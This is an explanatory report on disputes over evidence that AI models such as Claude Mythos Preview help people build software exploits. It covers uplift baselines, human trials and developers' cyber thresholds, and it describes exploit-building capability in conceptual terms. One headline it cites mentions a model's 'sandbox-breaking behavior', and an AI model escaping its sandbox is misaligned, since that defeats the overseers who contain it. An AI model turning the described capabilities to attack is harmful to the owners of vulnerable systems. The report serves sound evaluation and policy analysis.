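# Outside critiques of the evidence for official claims that AI helps people build exploits

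## What do official bodies say about AI and exploit development, and who disputes it?

Exploit development means turning a software flaw into a working attack. Only a small number of specialists used to do it, and a single attack could take them days or weeks. AI models can now do a large part of that work, and their developers and several governments have published findings on how much the models help. Security researchers, policy analysts and groups that rate AI companies have asked whether the published evidence supports those findings. Much of the argument concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and chose not to release to the public.

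### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

An online shop might let customers type in how many of each item they want, without ruling out negative numbers. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An order for one coat and minus two scarves that brings the bill to zero is an exploit, which is working code or input that uses the vulnerability to make the software do what it should not. The flaw is a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it and so has not fixed it. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw is called an n-day, and it can still harm any shop that has not installed the update.

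Flaws that become public usually receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier in a catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains with US government money. A CVE records that a flaw exists, not that anyone has used it in an attack. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, reports that the catalogue grew by more than 48,000 entries in 2025 and that attackers actively exploited only about 1% of them.

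In the shop example, the flaw is easy to turn into an exploit. But suppose the checkout also rejects any bill below the cost of postage. The flaw is still there, and anyone can demonstrate it by making the total drop, but getting a free coat now requires a cleverer order or a second flaw. Serious software has many such extra defences. A "proof of concept" demonstrates that a bug exists and that an attacker can reach it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that it does not establish that an attacker could do any harm. To do harm, an attacker has to build "primitives", such as the power to read or overwrite a chosen piece of memory, and combine them into a complete attack.

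The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, shows why combining flaws matters. It shuffles where its code and data sit in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what the overwrite will hit. The first flaw becomes useful only once a second flaw, which leaks the contents of memory, lets the attacker work out the layout.

In Anthropic's own tests, its model found some flaws that it could not exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account of the April launch, reports that the model found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but could not exploit them even after several thousand scans. It succeeded with local attacks, in which someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine takes full control of it. The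 model also found a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate abilities, and an attacker with a new target needs both. A model can improve greatly at one and only a little at the other. For this reason, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes the two at the outset. People on both sides of the dispute have often conflated them, using results about finding vulnerabilities to answer claims about building exploits.

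### Who publishes official findings

The most detailed findings come from the developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish long technical reports with test results for each of their major models. Anthropic and OpenAI call these reports system cards. The evidence is mostly scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Anthropic added searches of real software for unknown flaws. The results matter inside each company because its framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it says it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covers tests under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and tests of cybersecurity skill.

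Government test institutes run their own experiments on developers' models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI cyber abilities since 2023. It uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden string, and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a long attack step by step. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already moving fast. It also said that nobody defends the ranges and that a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

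The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, and publishes judgements instead of scores. Its probability terms, such as "highly likely" and "realistic possibility", each correspond to a stated range on a government yardstick. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC judged it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. It also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The agency has since issued an assessment that looks ahead to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*.

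The NCSC's tone has become more urgent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the AI chapter of its latest annual review, the agency judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. In November, the journalist Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the agency's head, Richard Horne, spoke of a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Officials pointed to the surge in flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, though experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

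Agencies also pass on developers' claims. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, attributes to Anthropic the claim that Mythos Preview can turn zero-days into working exploits. The next paragraph states, without attribution, that the model has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

About thirty governments back the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its expert writers review published research and do not test models themselves, so its conclusions about exploit development depend on what developers, institutes and academics have made public.

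### What Anthropic claimed on 7 April 2026

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company wrote that Mythos Preview had identified thousands of zero-days over a few weeks, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote that the model had found nearly all of them, and built many related exploits, without human steering.

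The announcement led with three examples. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. In the third, the model chained several Linux kernel flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. The Linux case is about exploitation, while the other two are mainly about finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

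The technical account also reports that the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an attack that gives anyone on the internet full control of the machine without logging in. Carlini and colleagues say no human took part after the first request.

They also describe their procedure, which was simple. They placed a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model in parallel, each starting from a different file, beginning with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy then checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

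Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening for a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. They say the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 almost never developed an exploit on its own. In one test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it succeeded twice, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. They add that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to develop exploits, and they attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

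In May, Cheng and colleagues, also at Anthropic, called the model's ability to develop exploits a "step-change". They wrote that the company had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into primitives and join those into complete attacks, and less about its ability to find complex flaws.

### Project Glasswing and the models that followed

Anthropic responded to its own findings by restricting access to Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It also promised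 a public report on the results within 90 days.

The stated purpose was to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated bug-hunting tools did, but fear that attackers may benefit more until then. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted the most important software repaired first. By June the programme had grown to about 200 organisations, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. In October Anthropic began moving its members into a wider scheme that gives vetted security professionals access to its strongest models.

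By then Mythos Preview was no longer the strongest model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards that block or reroute risky security requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, describes it as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released up to September. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that it has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but different safeguards.

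Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities in a test, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that it had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Both results concern finding flaws, not exploiting them. The April claims are thus a poor guide to the limits of AI in December 2026, but they are a useful test of how well evidence supports official findings because outsiders have had eight months to examine them.

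### The critics and their complaints

Security practitioners judge the claims by what they see in their own code and tools. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. After a Mythos Preview scan of curl, he saw no evidence that the model found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had, and he called the launch a marketing stunt. AISLE, a startup that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased.

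Governance analysts look at who produced the evidence and what governments can safely conclude from it. IAPS observes that most evaluations, including those of Mythos, rely mainly on the developer's own reporting. It still urges policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk that requires urgent action. Epoch AI also accepts that Mythos is a large advance in exploit development, and doubts only how far it has moved ahead in finding flaws.

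Groups that rate AI companies, such as the Future of Life Institute with its AI Safety Index, have the narrower task of grading developers' safety practices. They have to decide how much credit to give a company for tests that nobody outside it can repeat.

Four complaints recur among these critics. One concerns the baseline for measuring "uplift", the improvement in what people can do with an AI model compared with a stated alternative. That alternative, the baseline, might be a web search, last year's model or a free one, and the uplift depends on which is chosen. Epoch AI raises a version of this problem with the Glasswing results. The participating companies recorded far more flaws than before, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on looking, and older models with the same money might have found many of the same flaws.

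Another complaint is that official bodies use similar words for different things. Anthropic's "step-change" refers to building exploits, while AISI's "step up" refers to scores on its own challenges and ranges. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* uses "step change" for offensive capability as a whole. A reader could easily mistake the three for confirmations of a single finding.

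Outsiders also object that they cannot see the work. When Anthropic made its announcement, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have given attackers access to them. Anthropic follows coordinated disclosure: it tells the software maker about a flaw privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. In the meantime, it published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that will later prove a document existed in April without revealing its contents. Carlini and colleagues concede that this makes some of their claims difficult to verify.

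The last complaint is about motive. Anthropic sells access to Mythos Preview, the model whose capabilities it describes, and set its price at five times that of Opus 4.6. Some critics also have products to sell. AISLE argues that cheap models can do much of the work if they have good tools around them, which is also an argument for buying AISLE's tools.

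## Uplift compared with what?

The complaint about baselines is partly a matter of arithmetic. Researchers can subtract the baseline result from the result with the model, or divide one by the other. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide:

U = HAI / H

HAI is the performance of people with the model, and H is the performance of people without it. If HAI divided by H is 1, the model made no difference, and if it is 5, people with the model did five times as well. Subtracting H from HAI gives the number of extra people in every hundred who succeed. With either measure, a developer can raise its uplift figure just by choosing a weaker comparison.

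### One result against five baselines

The numbers in this example are invented. A company asks people with some programming experience to turn a known flaw into a working exploit within a day. With the company's new model, 40% succeed. Among similar people, 30% succeed with the company's previous model, 10% with web search and ordinary security tools, and 5% with neither AI nor the internet. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, 35% succeed when the model runs in a good scaffold, the software that gives it tools and checks its output. Among professional exploit developers using their usual software, 50% succeed.

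| Comparison | Success rate | Uplift from new model, in percentage points | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no internet | 5% | 35 | 8.0 |
| Web search and ordinary tools | 10% | 30 | 4.0 |
| Developer's previous model | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Open-weight model in a good scaffold | 35% | 5 | 1.1 |
| Expert with existing software | 50% | −10 | 0.8 |

The company could truthfully announce that its model makes people eight times as likely to succeed, while a critic could truthfully reply that it raises their success rate by five percentage points over what they could achieve with tools anyone can download.

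Real attackers have the internet, so we can learn little from the figure of eight. Vaccaro and colleagues want the people without AI to have search engines, documentation and other common tools, because taking these away would make the model look more useful than it is. But a web-search baseline is hard to keep free of AI, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their links. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that people in the control group may also use commercial AI tools after hours. If they do, H goes up and the measured uplift goes down, though the model is no less capable.

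Comparing a new release with the previous model shows what the release adds. This is also easy to do, since the developer already has both models and can run the same test on each. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it tested Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6 on Firefox, though both models worked without people.

The comparison with open-weight models matters most when a company is deciding whether to release a model, because attackers can use the open models whatever the company does. AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. With the current gap, a developer's second most recent model is a fair stand-in for the open-weight baseline. AISI cautioned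 that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

Experts are the right comparison for anyone worried about how many people can mount an attack. If novices with a model do as well as specialists without one, a scarce skill has become common. Experts also provide a measure of difficulty. AISI tracks "time horizons", which describe the tasks a model can complete by how long human experts would need to do them. It calls these inexact predictors of performance, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

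The right baseline depends on the purpose and partly on which attacker one has in mind. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers routinely leave the attacker implicit, and should state the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run a test. A teenager with a laptop and a criminal group with a patient expert have different values of H, so they would get different uplift from the same model.

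### Do AI tools already on sale count?

A model crosses the cyber threshold in Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework if it provides "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" to a moderately skilled attacker. The uplift has to be enough for that person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, but does not say whether other companies' AI models also count.

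Read literally, they are, because anyone can buy access to a commercial model or download an open one. But suppose, to stay with the invented numbers, that companies take turns releasing models, each of which adds five points to the best result then available. No single release would look like a material change, yet after six of them the success rate would have risen from 10% to 40%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) saw a similar danger when they reviewed twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

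Leaving AI tools out of the baseline has the opposite fault. A company would then have to restrict even a model weaker than one already free to download, which would burden honest users without hindering attackers. Companies would do better to publish uplift over both search and ordinary tools and the best AI available to the public, as two separate figures. The first shows how much AI as a whole has increased the danger, and the second shows how much of that increase the company can still prevent.

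The word "material" is no clearer. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled what "significant" uplift means, so developers have to use their own judgement. The report's publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. It suggests that the industry should try to agree on a definition.

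### Time, money and the measure of success

Success rates don't measure speed. If a model lets an expert finish in two hours an exploit that would otherwise have taken twenty, the expert works ten times faster, but the uplift in success is zero. Speed can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that in the invented example an attempt takes four hours with the new model and two with its predecessor. In an eight-hour day, someone working through a list of similar targets can expect 0.8 exploits from two attempts with the new model and 1.2 from four attempts with the old one.

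A lower price per attempt can also make up for a lower success rate. If each attempt costs $50 with the new model and $10 with the open-weight one, $1,000 buys 20 attempts and about 8 exploits with the first, and 100 attempts and about 35 exploits with the second. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, another open model. These averages cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. A lower price doesn't help an attacker who needs to break one hard target if the cheaper model can't break it.

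Results also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, the model is allowed to use. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a ceiling. A comparison at one limit may therefore not hold at another, and a fair comparison has to state the resources available to each side.

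NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the hacking platform Hack The Box, produced several estimates of AI's advantage. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents completed at least one of the 36 challenges, against 46% of 958 human-only teams, a ratio of 1.6. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only teams' rate overall, but only 1.7 times among the top 5% of teams. The top AI teams still finished much faster. Teams chose which category to enter, so some of the gap may reflect who signed up rather than what the AI did for them.

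### Why a model's own score is not uplift

A benchmark score measures what a model does by itself. It doesn't measure what a person can do alone, and often doesn't measure what a person can do with the model either. Some researchers nevertheless use the word "uplift" for tests of this kind. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studies how AI-written code "uplifts" low-skilled attackers. It uses a benchmark of eight tasks, split into harmless-looking steps to see whether models will help. The results are useful, but they don't measure the difference between what such attackers achieve with the model and without it.

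How well a model performs on its own can be a poor guide to how much it helps a person, in either direction. In biology, models do well on written tests, but the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no clear benefit in the laboratory. In the trial, 153 novices attempted tasks that together modelled the steps of building a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. The novices still had to do the physical work themselves. Hacking involves much less physical work, since an AI agent can run the commands itself, and the person may turn out to be less capable than the AI.

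In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. They gave 41 of the 95 competitors an AI assistant and recorded their conversations with it. They also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second, in about a fifth of the running time and for $96.32. Competitors with assistants often held themselves back with vague prompts and missing context. Under pressure, many handed over whole tasks, and novices tended to repeat the same question in the hope of a better answer.

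Every participant in the study had the assistant, so the study cannot show how much the assistant helped. It does show that testing people who use AI may understate what the AI can do, and that testing the AI alone may overstate what most people get from it.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose that studies report three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Besides the uplift ratio, this allows a "synergy ratio", which divides the joint result by whichever of the other two is higher:

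S = HAI / max(H, AI)

Suppose the new model in the invented example solves 50% of the tasks by itself. People with web search succeed 10% of the time and people with the model 40%, so U is 4, but S is 0.8. The model helps people a great deal, but they would get better results by letting it work alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses this design, with experts as a fourth group.

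When nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model lets people do something they could not do alone, and want such results to get the closest scrutiny. But a small group can score zero by chance. If none of 20 people succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

This is one reason the proposal asks developers to publish confidence intervals, the range of values that the data leave plausible. If the invented trial had 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for the fourfold uplift over web search would be roughly 1.6 to 10. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, since missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 50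 people per group to distinguish 40% from 10% to that standard, and about 2,400 per group to distinguish 40% from 35%. A fairly small human trial can thus settle the comparison with web search, but the comparison with an open-weight model, which bears most directly on release, may require too many participants to be feasible.

Researchers disagree on how strict the statistics should be. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the limit at 0.5% for new causal claims, which requires even larger groups. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal tests for such studies and recommends carefully describing how AI changes what people do. For a decision about releasing a model, the 5% limit seems the most reasonable, as long as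 nobody treats "not significant" as "no effect". Vaccaro and colleagues guard against that mistake by asking for equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect large enough to matter.

### Trials of AI help with hacking

Few such trials exist. A review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists nine earlier results on harmful tasks, only one of which concerns hacking. In that study, Meta had 62 of its own staff attempt a cybersecurity challenge with and without a model, and found no significant difference in completion. Groups that rate AI companies have also complained about the lack of trials.

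The main new study from 2025 and 2026 is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 157 people of differing skill and gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. These multi-step attacks drew on network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the trial covers exploit development as one part of a longer task.

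The differences in whole-chain completion were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. AI helped novices most with the opening questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants who finished were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

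This is weak evidence of uplift, and even weaker evidence of no uplift. The researchers divided 157 people by AI access and by skill, which left an average of at most about 40 people per group, and a real difference of 18 points can easily fall short of significance in groups that small. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains could not reveal a difference in completion. The speed figures compare only people who finished, and if AI helped some weaker participants finish, the two sets of finishers were not comparable.

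The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. Safeguards would hinder an attacker with an open-weight model much less, because AISI reported that they barely impeded its tests of such models. The trial fairly measures what the public could do with commercial chatbots in late 2025, but it probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do with equally capable AI.

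### Are human trials still worth running?

Developers and test institutes can reasonably reply to the demand for more trials that trials are hard to run well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarises interviews with 16 people who had run them, in cybersecurity and other fields. The models they tested changed quickly, participants differed in how well they used AI, and ordinary users' access to AI kept shifting the baseline. A trial can keep the same version of a model throughout, but people may have stopped using that version by the time the results appear.

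RAND's own trial, whose results came out on 28 May 2026, is the best illustration. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and mostly dealt with processes that had stopped responding. In RAND's trial, people using 2025 chatbots had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

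Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the retest cannot show how much each contributed. Either way, the May result would have badly misled a reader who took it as a guide to the models on sale that month.

To address the problem of delay, Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. They would use it to forecast the effect of each new release, and run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast crosses a danger threshold. Hacking has had only a handful of trials, too few to fit such a model, and a relationship learned from people typing questions to a chatbot may not hold once agents do the work.

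A deeper objection is that uplift means help to a person, whose skill hardly matters if an agent can carry out an attack from one sentence of instruction. The Frontier Model Forum finds two main kinds of cyber threshold in its members' frameworks: significant help to people with little expertise, and attacks that a model carries out from start to finish without human intervention. A human trial is relevant to the first, but for the second it makes more sense to test the agent alone, provided that the test resembles a real target. Sperisen and colleagues say their own challenges don't meet that condition, because nobody was defending the systems.

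Under this objection, evaluators no longer need a control group of people, but they still need a baseline. A new agent that breaks into a test network adds little if last year's agent, or a free one, could do it too. A developer can also compare two agents more quickly and cheaply than running human trials, by testing both on the same targets thousands of times, with the same budget for each, to get narrow confidence intervals.

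Researchers can still use human trials to answer the question that RAND's retest left open. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that technically skilled people failed to complete in 2025, but the people who ran the tool were researchers. A small trial that gave novices the agent and a target would show how many can get it running, notice when it is stuck and recognise a working attack.

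## Do official bodies mean the same thing by the same words?

The meaning of an official finding depends on more than the choice of baseline. "High" refers to a developer's threshold for a model, "step up" to a comparison of test scores, and "highly likely" to the probability of more attacks in the future.

### Thresholds set by developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of cyber ability. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened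 targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from December 2025, describes High differently. It applies the term to models that can either develop zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This definition is stricter about exploit development but looser about attacks, because a model qualifies by helping with them even if it automates nothing.

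OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, introduced a third version in May 2026. It repeats most of the High wording under the name "Tier 2" but adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations. Although the *Preparedness Framework* describes nearly the same ability, its financial threshold for severe harm is at least a hundred times higher. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

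Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, includes harm in its threshold. It defines "Cyber uplift level 1" as enough uplift with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on attackers and defenders as well as on the model. Suppose a model could automatically find and exploit flaws in the booking software that small hotels use. Thieves who now need a specialist for each hotel could then rob thousands of them. Because the model removes that bottleneck, it would plausibly meet OpenAI's threshold for High, but it would probably remain below Google's level if total losses stayed in the low millions.

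Google also sets an earlier "alert threshold", meant to flag that a model may reach the level before its next full assessment. Crossing it leads to closer analysis and a response plan. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold. A report that a model has crossed it therefore doesn't mean Google has found dangerous uplift yet. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the April 2026 version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

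Anthropic has had no equivalent label. The 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no threshold for it. Even without a label, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical, with tighter limits on the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

### Comparisons and probabilities from governments

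AISI attaches no threshold or safeguard to its phrase "step up", and developers use the phrase as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called that model's results on the company's own cyber range a "clear step up". Seven months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra called that model "a significant step up in cyber capabilities". OpenAI thought the earlier model might be High and rates the later one Critical, so the phrase alone doesn't indicate how capable a model is.

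The NCSC's probability terms are more exact, but they describe the likelihood of events rather than the abilities of a model. On the British government's yardstick, "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, and "unlikely" 25% to 35%. So when the agency judged in 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, it gave them about a three-in-ten chance of happening. A better model, slower patching or more criminals could each raise that figure.

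The International AI Safety Report, as a review of other people's research, sets no threshold, and its writers make no policy recommendations.

| Term | What it measures | Baseline | Evidence required | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Ability to remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date given | Tests and expert judgement; OpenAI also acts when it cannot rule High out | Safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use (disputed) |
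| OpenAI: Critical | Ability to exploit many hardened systems, or attack them in new ways, without human help | None stated | Tests and expert judgement | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Google: cyber uplift level 1 | Added expected harm from high-impact attacks | A world without generative AI | Tests, threat analysis and expert judgement | Tighter security for the model's weights; a reviewed safety case before outside release |
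| Google: alert threshold | Nearness to level 1 | The level itself | Test results, expert assessment or other information | Closer analysis and a response plan |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) | Cyber operations, as an ability to investigate | None fixed | Tests and expert advice | No automatic step |
| AISI: "step up" | Scores on challenges and cyber ranges | Earlier models | AISI's own tests | Nothing automatic |
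| NCSC: "highly likely" | Probability of a future development | None; the estimate is of the event itself | Intelligence, industry knowledge and research | Advice to government and organisations |
| International AI Safety Report | The state of published evidence | Whatever each study used | Published research | Nothing automatic |

### Which differences matter?

Some of these differences are useful, because a single scale would not work well for people making different decisions. A hospital deciding how quickly to install updates needs to know how likely an attack is, while a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the model can do.

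OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have to decide which safeguards a model needs, but their terms cannot be converted into one another. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a US think tank, praises OpenAI for disclosing a good deal about Astra but observes that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and does the assessing itself. The institute argues that nobody outside the company can say whether the label matches another developer's level. The published definitions bear this out, because neither "reasonably hardened" nor "many" comes with a number, and Google's level depends on a forecast of harm that OpenAI's does not require.

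Shared tests would help more than a shared vocabulary, even if one company called its model High and the other had no equivalent term. A shared vocabulary would not fix this problem if each company still applied it privately to different tests.

The baselines also change between stages of a decision. Google excludes all generative AI from the baseline when it assesses whether a model has reached the cyber level, but it considers rival models when it then decides whether release is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, so it could release a model that has reached the cyber level.

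### Having an ability, possibly having it, and attackers gaining from it

A developer can support the claim "This model can automate exploit development" with a demonstration. "We cannot rule out that it can" is a much weaker claim, and a company may have to make it because the model is strong or because the tests are poor. "Attackers are gaining from it" is a claim about people outside the laboratory. No test of a model can establish it, and the surge in fixes that British officials pointed to in November does not establish it either.

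OpenAI has made the weaker claim twice. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls and continued the rest.

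By 1 September, OpenAI was ready to make the stronger claim that a model had met the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first to do so and gave some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained answers, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that were disclosed between June and August. On that test, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it had not been told about. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account, using flaws it had found itself.

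That is strong direct evidence of exploit development, which is different from failing to rule something out. But it doesn't strictly meet the definition, because the examples cover only browsers and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. Readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement about the rest.

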